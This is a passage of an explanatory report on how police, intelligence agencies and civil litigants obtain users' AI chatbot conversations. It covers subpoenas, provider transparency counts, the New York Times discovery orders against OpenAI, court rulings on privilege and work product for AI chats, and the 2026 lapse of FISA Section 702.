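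OpenAI's own rules are currently the main obstacle to a demand for the accounts of everyone who discussed arson. The company requires a request to contain enough information to "unambiguously identify" the accounts concerned. If a judge issued such a warrant anyway, OpenAI would have to comply or challenge it in court. Pfefferkorn warns that complying would lead to more such warrants. Google received roughly 9,000 geofence requests in 2019, and by 2021 they made up more than a quarter of the warrants it received in the United States.

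### Subpoenas for names, and data for sale

Investigators who only want to identify a user can do so without going to a judge. Many agencies can issue an administrative subpoena, which Oracle (2026) defines as a formal order for information that a government agency issues "without prior judicial oversight". State attorneys general have similar powers. In August 2026, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) used a state statute to demand documents from OpenAI about a security incident. That subpoena concerned the company's conduct, not its users' chats, but the same kind of subpoena can be used to obtain a user's name and payment details.

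When the government already has a text, it may need only the writer's name. The Justice Department has used subpoenas to find out who was criticising Immigration and Customs Enforcement on Reddit and X, and some of the people affected have asked a judge to throw the subpoenas out, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Wants to Know Who on Reddit, X Criticizes ICE’s Tactics*. Their lawyers call the effort intimidation even if no charges follow. Those posts were public, but chats normally are not, so the closest equivalent would be a user posting a screenshot of a ChatGPT conversation under a pseudonym. The department could then ask OpenAI whose account the conversation came from, though OpenAI might reasonably insist on a warrant if it had to search the content of chats to answer.

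The government can also buy data. The Stored Communications Act bars covered providers from voluntarily giving customer records to the government but lets them share non-content records with private companies. Data brokers, which collect and sell personal information, are usually not covered providers and can sell what they have to government agencies. Resch reports that federal agencies buy location data from the advertising industry to get the equivalent of a geofence search without a warrant.

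More than 100 organisations asked Congress in March 2026 to require a court order for such purchases. Their letter, Demand Progress' *Artificial Intelligence, Mass Surveillance, and Reform of Section 702 of FISA* (2026), notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill with this requirement during the previous debate over Section 702, and that Montana adopted a rule for its own state agencies in 2025. The organisations fear that AI will make purchased data far more revealing by combining scattered records about the same person.

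None of these examples involves buying chat logs. If AI companies are covered providers, the Act generally forbids them from selling the contents of chats to anyone without the user's consent. It is less likely to stop a browser extension that copies the user's screen. Advertising and browsing data could also show that someone visited an assistant late at night from a clinic's car park, and a buyer could infer something about the conversation from that without seeing the text.

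### How many chats governments obtain

OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts of government requests every six months. OpenAI received 8 requests for content in the first half of 2024, 13 in the second half, and 146 in the first half of 2026. Anthropic received no requests of any kind in the first half of 2025 and its first two requests for content in the second half. In the table, the first figure in brackets is the number of requests that led to disclosure, and the second is the number of accounts. OpenAI counts only accounts whose data it disclosed, while Anthropic counts all accounts covered by the requests. The table omits OpenAI's figures for the first half of 2025, and OpenAI's 2026 page gives only the number of requests.

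| Provider | Period | Content requests | Non-content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Jan–June 2024 | 8 (6; 11 accounts) | 29 (18; 49 accounts) | 0 |
| OpenAI | July–Dec 2024 | 13 (10; 17 accounts) | 57 (43; 114 accounts) | 1 (1; 1 account) |
| OpenAI | July–Dec 2025 | 75 (62; 84 accounts) | 224 (146; 307 accounts) | 10 (1; 1 account) |
| OpenAI | Jan–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |
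| Anthropic | Jan–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic | July–Dec 2025 | 2 (2; 8 accounts) | 20 (7; 55 accounts) | 0 |

Requests to OpenAI for content rose about eighteenfold in two years, and requests for non-content data rose about twenty-onefold. ChatGPT also gained many users over that period, so the risk to each user grew more slowly. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed content for 83% of content requests and non-content data for 65% of non-content requests. Anthropic disclosed data for 7 of 20 non-content requests, though with so few requests the rate could easily change.

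The numbers are tiny beside the number of users. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, and OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts in that half-year:

84 ÷ 800,000,000 ≈ 0.0000001, or about one user in 9.5 million.

This figure is rough because accounts are not the same as weekly users. It is also a worldwide average. If all 84 accounts belonged to Americans, and Americans made up a tenth of users, the rate for Americans would be about one in 950,000. If each content request in the first half of 2026 exposed as many accounts on average as in the previous half-year, about 164 accounts would have been exposed. All of these figures suggest that a typical user's chats are very unlikely to reach the police through a demand on OpenAI. The risk falls mostly on people the police are already investigating, and for them it is far higher.

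The counts exclude chats that police find by searching a phone, with the owner's consent or under a warrant, and data that agencies buy. They also exclude reports that providers make on their own initiative. OpenAI sent 126,597 such reports about suspected child exploitation to a national clearinghouse in the first half of 2026. National security demands appear only as a range, which for OpenAI was 0 to 249 in the second half of 2025. Anthropic publishes its range a year late.

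Some requests go to someone other than the AI company. Anthropic encourages agencies to approach its customers directly where possible. If the truck driver had used an assistant on an employer's account, the police might get the chat from the employer, and Anthropic would have no request to report. Other AI companies, including xAI, have also received demands.

Even for the requests they cover, the totals show little about what the government learned. The data disclosed from one account could be a single conversation or three years of them. OpenAI does not say how many requests came with gag orders, what crimes the police were investigating, or how many demands sought whoever had entered a certain prompt instead of naming a user. If a reverse warrant made the company search every user's chats and disclose two accounts, it would appear in the report as one request and two accounts.

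## Civil lawsuits, preserved chats and legal privilege

The companies' counts of government requests do not include private lawsuits. The motorist the truck driver injured cannot get a search warrant, but suing gives the motorist the right to demand the chats from the driver.

### Demanding chats from the user

American courts call this process discovery. Before a trial, each side can demand documents relevant to the dispute, and the other side must produce any in its "possession, custody, or control". A chat in the driver's ChatGPT account qualifies because the driver can log in and copy it. The motorist's lawyer can request it without probable cause or a judge's permission. If the driver objects that the request is irrelevant or out of proportion to the case, a judge decides. The judge would probably allow a request for chats about numb hands and blurred vision, because the case may depend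 on whether the driver knew of a medical problem, but would probably reject a request for every chat from the past three years.

The lawyer can also question the driver under oath about what they asked ChatGPT. Once a lawsuit is likely, the driver has a duty to keep relevant evidence. The driver broke no rule by deleting the chat long before the crash, but a judge could have penalized them for deleting it after the motorist sued.

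The Washington Post's August 2026 count of 12 cases, drawn from public records and local news stories, includes civil lawsuits as well as prosecutions (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026, *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*). One plaintiff, a teenager known in court papers as R.K.C., sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube over social media addiction and harm to his mental health. Defence lawyers put his ChatGPT conversations into the public record, including one in which he asked what his father had meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. His claim made his state of mind relevant, so he would have struggled to keep such chats out of the case. One of his lawyers said the chats did not affect the outcome.

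In Michigan, a tyre salesman's former employer accused him of soliciting its customers for a rival. His lawyer volunteered a complete search of his devices, which was more than the rules required. The employer found that he had asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could still retrieve an email he had deleted, even under a subpoena. In August 2026 the judge found "compelling evidence" that he had intentionally withheld information and awarded the employer some of its legal fees.

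### Demanding chats from the provider

The motorist's lawyer will usually fail if they ask OpenAI for the text of the chats. The Stored Communications Act forbids covered providers from disclosing content except in listed situations, and a subpoena in a civil lawsuit is not one of them. The Act does allow disclosure with the user's consent, and judges have sometimes avoided the ban by ordering a litigant to consent. The ban does not cover private parties' requests for non-content data, so the lawyer could still subpoena the driver's login times.

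This protection depends on whether the Act covers AI assistants, which is unsettled. It may also depend on whether OpenAI merely stores a prompt or is its recipient. The Act allows disclosure with the intended recipient's consent, so a company that counts as the recipient might be able to consent itself.

Under the policy on civil requests it published in April 2026, OpenAI accepts subpoenas and court orders from the Santa Clara Superior Court and the federal district court for Northern California. Lawyers elsewhere must first have a California court adopt their demand. They must also identify the account, for example by email address, and specify the records and period they want. If they want an opponent's data, OpenAI may object until they have exhausted discovery from that person. OpenAI promises to produce only what the law permits, but the policy does not mention the Stored Communications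 Act.

### The New York Times and 20 million conversations

A provider finds it harder to keep chats out of a lawsuit when it is the defendant. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023, accusing them of using its articles to build their AI systems, and other news organisations followed. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's output logs as evidence of how it used their work.

In January 2025 the publishers complained that OpenAI was deleting some of its output logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make the company keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI replied that users' requests and privacy laws around the world prevented this. By May it had not said whether it would preserve these chats without a court order, and the publishers had submitted a letter suggesting there were a significant number of them.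 On 13 May, Wang (2025) ordered the company to "preserve and segregate" all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user or a privacy law required their deletion (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

The software developer Willison notes that this included temporary chats. It also included answers that OpenAI supplies to other companies' software, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days. OpenAI (2025) protested the next day that the order made it disregard its legal and ethical commitments to hundreds of millions of people and organisations. Wang declined to reconsider because she thought it was too early to judge whether the burden was proportionate.

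In June the district judge, Sidney Stein, also left the order in place. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Some probably would, but the order also covered deleted chats that had nothing to do with copyright, such as a question about multiple sclerosis.

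OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted chats lasted about four and a half months. *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, 2025) explains that Wang approved an agreement in October that ended the duty as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and to continue preserving data from certain accounts that the parties had listed. A chat that an American deleted in July 2025 may therefore still exist, while one deleted in July 2026 should have disappeared on the normal schedule.

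The chats OpenAI had to hand over were a different set. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, they came from consumer accounts between December 2022 and November 2024, and excluded deleted, temporary and Enterprise chats. eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* reports that the publishers had asked for 120 million chats, and that OpenAI had offered 20 million but then proposed to search that sample for keywords instead of handing over all of it. Wang asked why OpenAI had spent time and money removing identifying details from the whole sample if it had never intended to produce it. She ordered full production on 7 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that she refused to reconsider in December because OpenAI had not shown how the disclosure would endanger users' privacy.

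OpenAI appealed to Stein. Its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) argued that the sample contained a great deal of private and "even privileged" information about users who had no stake in the case. It also cited a 2010 article by Paul Ohm, the law professor who opposes reverse searches, on how anonymised data can still identify people.

Stein upheld the order in January 2026. He reasoned that chats unrelated to the publishers' articles could still be relevant because OpenAI claimed that its copying was fair use, and a broad sample might show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the publishers' work. He also found no rule requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026).

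Stein relied on three safeguards for users' privacy: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order limiting what the parties could do with the material. OpenAI had cited a securities case about wiretapped telephone calls. The law firm Jones Walker reports that Stein accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests but found the wiretap case different because ChatGPT users "voluntarily submitted their communications" to the company.

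That is a fair distinction from a wiretap, whose targets don't know they are being recorded. But people who confide in ChatGPT have not chosen to share their chats with a newspaper's lawyers, so their privacy depends on the safeguards. Removing names is the least reliable of these, since the text of a chat can still identify its writer. The protective order probably protects users more, because it restricts what the lawyers can do even if they recognise someone.

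A smaller sample protects most conversations but may still expose many users. Suppose OpenAI picked the sample at random from 20 billion eligible chats. Each chat would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being included, and someone with 500 chats would have about a 39% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) of having at least one in the sample.

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before the company introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). In July, the publishers asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of hiding datasets and logs (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). In early November, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which could decide the case without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs,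 US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

The publishers want to know what ChatGPT produces, not who asked for it. Users in the sample risk having strangers read their chats or having the data leak, but the publishers are not trying to use these users' words against them. Bradley Heppner's chats put him in much more direct danger.

### Why Heppner's chats with Claude were not privileged

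Heppner, a financial executive, learned in 2025 that he was the target of a federal fraud investigation. Without any suggestion from his lawyers, he used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence. He entered some of what the lawyers had told him and later shared the results with them. In November, FBI agents searched his home with a warrant and seized devices and papers containing about 31 documents that recorded his exchanges with Claude. Prosecutors agreed not to read the documents until a judge had decided whether they were privileged.

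In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* that the defendant's chats with an AI assistant were not privileged (Rakoff, 2026). He first considered attorney-client privilege, which protects communications between a client and a lawyer if they are confidential and their purpose is legal advice. He found that the chats failed at least two of these three requirements, and perhaps all of them.

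Claude is not a lawyer, and Rakoff considered this enough to defeat the privilege claim. Some commentators had argued that typing into Claude is more like using an online word processor than communicating with someone. Rakoff answered that using a word processor does not make a document privileged either. He also quoted Robbins, the law professor who opposes an AI privilege, on the need for "a trusting human relationship".

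Rakoff cited Anthropic's privacy policy in concluding that Heppner could not reasonably have expected confidentiality. Users had agreed that the company could collect their prompts and Claude's replies, use them for training, and disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. In connection with disputes, the company could disclose them even without a subpoena. Rakoff also cited the January ruling in the OpenAI case to support the view that users lack substantial privacy interests in chats they voluntarily give to a provider. That ruling is weaker support than he suggests, because Stein had called the users' interests sincere and had relied on safeguards to protect them.

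The confidentiality part of the decision could affect many more people than Heppner, but he would have lost without it because Claude is not a lawyer. Its reasoning would also imply that clients lose the privilege when they email their lawyers under similar terms, which they do every day without losing it. Users who have refused to let Anthropic train on their chats might have a better claim to confidentiality than Heppner did, since Rakoff relied partly on training.

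Rakoff thought the third requirement, that the purpose be legal advice, was a closer call. If Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might have counted as their agent, as an expert who helps a lawyer sometimes does. Because Heppner had acted on his own, Rakoff asked whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself. Rakoff thought not, because Claude disclaims giving legal advice. When prosecutors asked Claude about this, it replied that it was not a lawyer and could not provide formal legal advice. That is poor evidence of Heppner's purpose, because people ask chatbots for legal advice despite such disclaimers.

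The documents did not become privileged when Heppner later gave them to his lawyers. Rakoff added that Heppner had waived any privilege over information from his lawyers by typing it into Claude. On that reasoning, a client who pastes a lawyer's email into a chatbot to get a plainer explanation could lose privilege over the advice.

The work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation, did not help Heppner either. Rakoff was willing to assume that Heppner had made the documents because he expected charges. But in Rakoff's view the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking, and Heppner's lawyers had not asked for the documents, which did not reflect their strategy when he made them. It was not enough that the documents affected the lawyers' strategy later.

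Another judge in the same district had taken a broader view in *Shih v. Petal Card* (2021), protecting communications that a litigant prepared without a lawyer's direction. Rakoff disagreed with that decision. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) describes his ruling on work product as surprising, and Roth and Wexler think it was wrong. A jury convicted Heppner in May.

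### Litigants who kept their AI material private

On the day Rakoff announced his decision in court, Patti (2026), a magistrate judge in Michigan, ruled the other way on work product in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. Sohyon Warner was suing the company Gilbarco without a lawyer, and Gilbarco demanded everything concerning her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. Patti refused the demand. He found that it was late and at best marginally relevant, and that the federal civil rules ordinarily prevent one party from obtaining what another has prepared for the lawsuit.

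Gilbarco argued that Warner had waived work-product protection by using ChatGPT. Patti replied that a litigant waives this protection only by disclosing material to an opponent, or in a way that makes an opponent likely to obtain it. He described ChatGPT and similar programs as "tools, not persons", even if they have administrators in the background. He also agreed with Warner that Gilbarco's theory would remove the protection from almost any document people now draft with software.

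The same order required Warner to sign releases for the records of two therapists and a doctor. Her AI material stayed private because she had prepared it for the lawsuit, regardless of how personal it was. The truck driver's question about multiple sclerosis would not get this protection, because the driver asked it long before there was any lawsuit.

Archie Morgan, who was suing his former employer for discrimination, also represented himself. The employer wanted to know which AI tool he was using, in case he had given it confidential company documents. In *Archie Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, Dominguez Braswell (2026) held that work-product protection could cover his use of AI, and that using a tool whose provider collects data did not automatically waive it. She still made him name any tool he had used with the confidential documents, because he had not shown how the name would reveal his strategy.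 She also barred both sides from putting such documents into most mainstream chatbots. She acknowledged that this disadvantages people without lawyers, who probably cannot afford business accounts with stricter terms.

A Florida ruling in October 2026, *Fontainebleau Florida Hotel v. Boteach*, falls between these decisions and *Heppner*. According to the law firm Crowell (2026), the court refused the defendant's request to shield all its communications with AI platforms. But the defendant could still claim protection for particular documents if it had evidence that it prepared them for litigation, even if no lawyer had directed the work.

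Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* presents the first two decisions as the same principles applied to different facts, which is partly right. A client can lose privilege, which protects a relationship with a lawyer, by telling almost any outsider. Work product protection covers preparation for a lawsuit and survives disclosure to an outsider who is unlikely to pass the material to the other side. Dominguez Braswell also pointed out that the civil rules did not govern Heppner's criminal case. She noted that Heppner had acted apart from his lawyer, whereas someone without a lawyer is both party and advocate.

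But differences in the facts only partly explain why the judges ruled differently. *Shih* was a civil case, so Rakoff's disagreement with it suggests that he would read the doctrine narrowly in civil lawsuits too. The judges also viewed AI assistants differently, with Rakoff treating Claude as a third party to whom Heppner had disclosed information and Patti treating ChatGPT as a tool Warner had used. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* supports Rakoff's position on privilege. On work product in civil cases, Patti and Dominguez Braswell have the stronger argument, because the text of the civil rule does not require a lawyer's involvement.

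### Privilege and the Fourth Amendment

*Heppner* does not establish that the police can obtain chats without a warrant. The FBI had a warrant, Heppner's lawyers did not challenge it, and Rakoff had to decide only whether prosecutors could use what the agents had found. A prosecutor might still cite the decision to argue that no warrant is needed, because Rakoff wrote that Heppner had no "reasonable expectation of confidentiality", which sounds much like the "reasonable expectation of privacy" that determines whether the Fourth Amendment applies.

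The Fourth Amendment governs how the government can obtain something, while privilege governs whether anyone can use it as evidence. Most diaries, for example, are not privileged, so an opponent in a lawsuit can demand the relevant pages, but the police generally need a warrant to take a diary from someone's home.

The confidentiality needed for privilege is also easier to lose than Fourth Amendment protection. A client who copies a friend into an email to a lawyer may well lose privilege over that email, but under *Warshak* the police would still need a warrant to get it from the email provider. Dominguez Braswell called the Fourth Amendment "a wholly different legal framework" but drew on *Warshak* and *Carpenter* for the general point that people do not give up all privacy by sending information through a company's system.

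Prosecutors can still use Rakoff's reading of the privacy policy to argue that users voluntarily disclose their chats. But he wrote four months before *Chatrie*, in which Google's own use of the location data did not defeat the claim to privacy, so his reasoning is probably somewhat less persuasive now.

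## Foreign intelligence surveillance under Section 702

Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress passed in 2008, intelligence agencies can obtain a foreigner's communications from an American company without a judge's approval for that individual. Police, by contrast, generally need a judge's approval before they read someone's chats, and both police and private litigants usually have to say whose chats they want. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection under it continues.

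### From a yearly certification to a search for an American

The attorney general and the director of national intelligence begin the process by submitting a certification to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and normally hears only from the government. The certification comes with the agencies' procedures for choosing targets, handling what they collect and searching it. As the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains, the court must either order the government to correct any shortcomings or approve the collection for up to a year. It reviews the procedures but does not approve individual targets.

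The government can then issue directives that require providers to help. A company that disobeys a valid directive faces fines of $250,000 a day or more, according to the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026).

The agencies choose the targets themselves. A target cannot be an American citizen or permanent resident, and the agency must reasonably believe the person is outside the United States. The agency must also be seeking foreign intelligence, which includes information about terrorism, espionage and American foreign policy, so a target need not be a suspect or a spy. The agency gives the provider a selector, such as the target's email address or phone number, and the provider hands over the communications linked to it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration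 of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

The agencies also collect data from the companies that run the internet's main cables. A chat with an assistant is encrypted on its way to the provider, so collecting from the cables would yield little readable text, and a directive to the provider would be much more useful.

Minimisation procedures limit how long the agencies may keep information about Americans and when they may share it. For example, intelligence reports usually replace an American's name with a general description. The agencies can generally keep unreviewed communications for about five years. If a user abroad deletes a ChatGPT conversation, OpenAI's copy may be gone within a month, while any copy an agency has collected may remain for years.

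In the last step, agency staff search the communications they have collected. They may search for an American by name or email address without a warrant, even though the agencies may not target Americans. The databases contain Americans' messages because of incidental collection, which means gathering Americans' communications while targeting a foreigner. An agency may not target a foreigner as a pretext for reading a particular American's messages. But if an American happens to write to a target, the agency may keep the message and search for it later.

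### Whether an AI company is a covered provider

The government can direct only an "electronic communication service provider" to help. FISA defines the term in six parts, two of which come from the Stored Communications Act.

| Category in the definition | Whether an AI company fits |
|---|---|
| Telecommunications carrier | No, unless it also runs a network |
| Electronic communication service | Arguably, since users send prompts and receive replies |
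| Remote computing service | Probably, since it stores and processes data for the public |
| Any other communication service provider with access to communications | Arguably, if an assistant is a communication service |
| Any other service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications (added in 2024) | Almost certainly |
| Officers, employees, custodians and agents of the above | Its staff would fit if the company did |

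Congress added the fifth category after the surveillance court and its appeals court ruled that a company fell outside the definition. The company's name is secret, but it reportedly operated a data centre. The new wording covers almost any business with access to a server or router, with a few exceptions such as homes, hotels and restaurants. The Justice Department told senators that it would use the addition only for the type of company in that dispute. This promise is not in the statute, so a later administration could abandon it.

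Even if the government keeps its promise, it probably doesn't need the new category to reach OpenAI or Anthropic. If Salgado and Pell are right that an AI company is a remote computing service, it is a covered provider under FISA too. A company could not easily accept that classification for the Stored Communications Act, which would protect its users from the police, and reject it for FISA, which would expose some of them to the intelligence agencies. If a court instead held that AI companies fell outside the Stored Communications Act, users would lose its protection, but the 2024 addition could still bring the companies under Section 702.

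Little is publicly known about whether the government has used Section 702 to collect AI chats. The Snowden documents named Google and Microsoft as sources of data, but they predate the AI assistants those companies now run. OpenAI publishes a range for the number of national security demands it receives. The range starts at zero and includes other kinds of demand, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI has received any Section 702 directives. No AI company appears to have publicly confirmed handing over chats under Section 702, but directives are secret, so the lack of confirmation is weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

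### A trade official, an importer and a truck driver

Suppose an official at Turkey's trade ministry uses ChatGPT in Ankara to prepare for tariff talks with Washington. The official has done nothing wrong, but the chats could reveal Turkey's negotiating position. Under the text of Section 702, an agency could target the official and require OpenAI to hand over the chats linked to the official's email address without a judge first finding probable cause.

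The Fourth Amendment is unlikely to protect the official's chats. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen from a search of his homes in Mexico. The chats may be on a server in the United States, but courts reviewing Section 702 have generally considered the target's location rather than the data's. In 2022 President Biden created a special court to review complaints from the European Union and other approved places, but the court does not tell complainants whether an agency collected their communications.

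The risk for an average foreign user is still small. If a tenth of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users were American, as assumed earlier, about 720 million lived elsewhere. If all 349,823 targets used ChatGPT, about one foreign user in 2,060 would be a target. The real proportion must be lower, because many targets presumably use other assistants or none, and a target can be an organisation. The risk could be much higher for a diplomat, a defence contractor or a journalist with good sources.

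Suppose an American importer has been exchanging emails with the official and pastes them into ChatGPT for a summary. The agency can collect the emails, including the importer's side of the exchange, from the official's email account. It cannot use Section 702 to demand the importer's chat, even though the chat contains a target's words, because the importer is not a target. If the importer asks ChatGPT to draft a reply and then emails it to the official, the agency can collect the reply but not the prompts that produced it.

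Until 2017, the National Security Agency (NSA) collected some internet traffic that merely mentioned a target's email address. Because pasted emails often include addresses, this "about" collection might have reached more conversations with AI assistants than current practice does. Congress banned it in 2024.

The third user is the truck driver who asked ChatGPT about multiple sclerosis. The driver is an American in the United States and talked to nobody else, so the agencies cannot lawfully obtain the chat under Section 702. They could mistake an American's location, for instance if a VPN makes the connection appear to come from abroad. But a foreign IP address alone would not justify targeting someone, because the agency also needs a foreign intelligence purpose.

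The driver is less exposed to incidental collection than the importer. An email normally leaves a copy in two people's accounts, so its privacy depends partly on whether the other person is a target. Most chats with an assistant have only one human participant, so if that person is not a target, an agency has no second account from which to collect the conversation. A chat shared by several people could be collected if one of them is a target abroad.

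A target's chats can still include information about Americans who take no part in them. The official might paste in the importer's emails, or ask ChatGPT how to deal with an American who drinks too much and owes money in Istanbul. An agency would then have collected a description that the importer never saw and could not correct. The assistant's reply might add mistakes. A later search for the importer's name could return all of this.

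FISA's definitions are also meant for people writing to each other, and they fit conversations with software poorly. The law treats a company incorporated in the United States as a US person, so if a court decided that OpenAI is the recipient of a prompt, every chat between the Turkish official and ChatGPT would technically be a communication with a US person. That would probably not prevent collection, since the target would still be a foreigner abroad.

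### The lapse and the fight over renewal

Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026, and the demand for a warrant was already familiar by then. Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, called it "important" in an interview for Bloomberg Government's *Embattled US Spy Law Up for Renewal Revives Call for Warrants* (2025).

Congress extended Section 702 twice in April for short periods. Between those extensions, the House passed a longer renewal that would have required federal law enforcement to get a lawyer's approval before targeted searches for Americans. It would also have required a written justification for each search and made deliberate misuse punishable by up to five years in prison, according to WYSU (2026). The Senate rejected it because House Republicans had attached an unrelated ban on a government digital currency.

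Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) reports that the second extension depended on an agreement to declassify a secret opinion of the surveillance court within 15 days. The court's March order approving the current collection was still unpublished in early December.

President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing official, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily, and Democratic support for renewal collapsed, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that a House vote failed. Section 702 expired for the first time on 12 June.

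Surveillance did not stop that day, because the law lets existing authorisations and directives run until they expire. Supporters of renewal had warned that it would "go dark". The court approved the current certifications on 17 March 2026, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027. The agencies can presumably keep adding targets, since the certifications do not name them.

The Congressional Research Service concludes that existing directives remain enforceable, though some commentators have suggested that companies might stop cooperating anyway. Yahoo tried this in 2008, when the predecessor of Section 702 had expired, and the surveillance court ordered it to comply. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for a warrant requirement, argues that companies now have no reason to refuse, because they face fines for refusing and keep their legal immunity if they comply.

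An AI company that had no directive before 12 June might have a better argument against a new one. The law keeps in force any directive already "issued", but it does not expressly mention new ones. The government could reply that the authorisation also continues, along with the power to issue directives under it. That reading seems more likely, but the 2008 ruling did not settle the point because it dealt with a directive issued before the lapse.

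The lapse changed so little in practice that the pressure on Congress soon eased. A month later, lawmakers seemed in no hurry to act (Roll Call, *Where has all the FISA fire gone?*, 2026). The midterm elections revived the dispute, because the Democrats who take control in January are more likely to insist on changes. In November the heads of the Justice Department, the CIA and the national intelligence office urged Congress to restore Section 702. Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026) reports that Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, described a plan to do so through the annual defence bill.

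Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wanted to act before January. He predicted that otherwise "it's going to be a very different 702 that gets reauthorized". Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator who has long sought a warrant requirement, opposed renewal without major reforms. On 6 December, dozens of House members from both parties asked their leaders to keep Section 702 out of must-pass bills (Prager, 2026, *Bipartisan Group Opposes Renewal of Warrantless Spying in End-of-Year Bills*). As of 8 December, Congress had not renewed Section 702.

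### What the agencies could do without Section 702

If Congress does nothing by 17 March, the agencies will have to rely mainly on two older powers to read foreigners' communications.

Title I of FISA allows surveillance inside the United States under individual court orders. The government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, and the attorney general must approve each application. The Turkish official might qualify as an agent of the Turkish government. A journalist in Ankara who is the official's confidant probably would not, though an agency could target the journalist under Section 702. Title I also applies to Americans, so the government could obtain an American's private chats if the court found probable cause that the user was working for a foreign power.

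The president can authorise some surveillance under Title I without a court order, but only of channels that only foreign powers use, or of signals other than speech from property they control. A commercial chatbot is open to everyone, so this exception is unlikely to cover it.

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, governs most intelligence collection outside the United States. It requires no court approval and allows bulk collection, but it doesn't let agencies force OpenAI to hand over a chat. They would have to intercept the conversation abroad, where encryption would usually make it unreadable, or break into a device. Six days before Section 702 lapsed, two Republican committee chairs, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to draft a new executive order "if necessary" to fill the gap. Such an order could not simply recreate Section 702, because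 FISA restricts electronic surveillance inside the United States to the methods Congress has approved.

A foreign user might try to escape Section 702 by switching to an assistant from outside the United States. The agencies could not serve a directive on that provider unless it also had a covered business in the United States. But they could still try to collect the chats under the executive order, with no court reviewing their procedures, and the provider's own government might also demand the chats.

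The lapse also ended the requirement that agencies get a court order before targeting an American abroad, because that requirement was in the same part of FISA as Section 702 and the whole part expired. Once existing orders run out, Americans whom the agencies monitor with equipment outside the country will depend mainly on the executive order for protection. It requires the attorney general, rather than a judge, to find probable cause.

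### A warrant for searches about Americans

Most of the debate in Congress is about the final step, when the FBI or another agency searches for an American in data it already has. Supporters of a warrant requirement say such a search gives the government an American's private messages without anyone showing probable cause against that person. They also point to past abuse. A court opinion released in 2023 revealed that FBI staff had improperly searched for 133 people arrested at racial justice protests and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. People who fear that the government will use foreign surveillance against its critics can cite these searches.

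One federal judge has agreed that these searches can require a warrant. In a ruling made public in January 2025, she held that the government had violated the Fourth Amendment by searching without a warrant for the communications of Agron Hasbajrami, a Brooklyn resident who had pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists. But she refused to exclude the evidence, because the officers had acted in good faith.

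Opponents answer that the government collected the messages lawfully, so looking at them again is not a new search. They also say that investigators often need to search before they have probable cause, for example to find out whether a foreign hacker has broken into an American company or whether someone is the target of a kidnapping plot. Kerr makes a similar argument about company records. An exception for emergencies or for victims who consent would cover some of these cases, but not those in which the investigator doesn't yet know who the victim is. In April 2024 a warrant amendment failed in the House on a tied vote of 212 to 212.

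The government also defends the programme by saying that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. That strongly supports collecting foreigners' communications, but it is a weak argument against requiring a warrant to search them for information about Americans, because the collection would continue. The relevant figure would be how often a search about an American has produced important information that a warrant requirement would have delayed or blocked.

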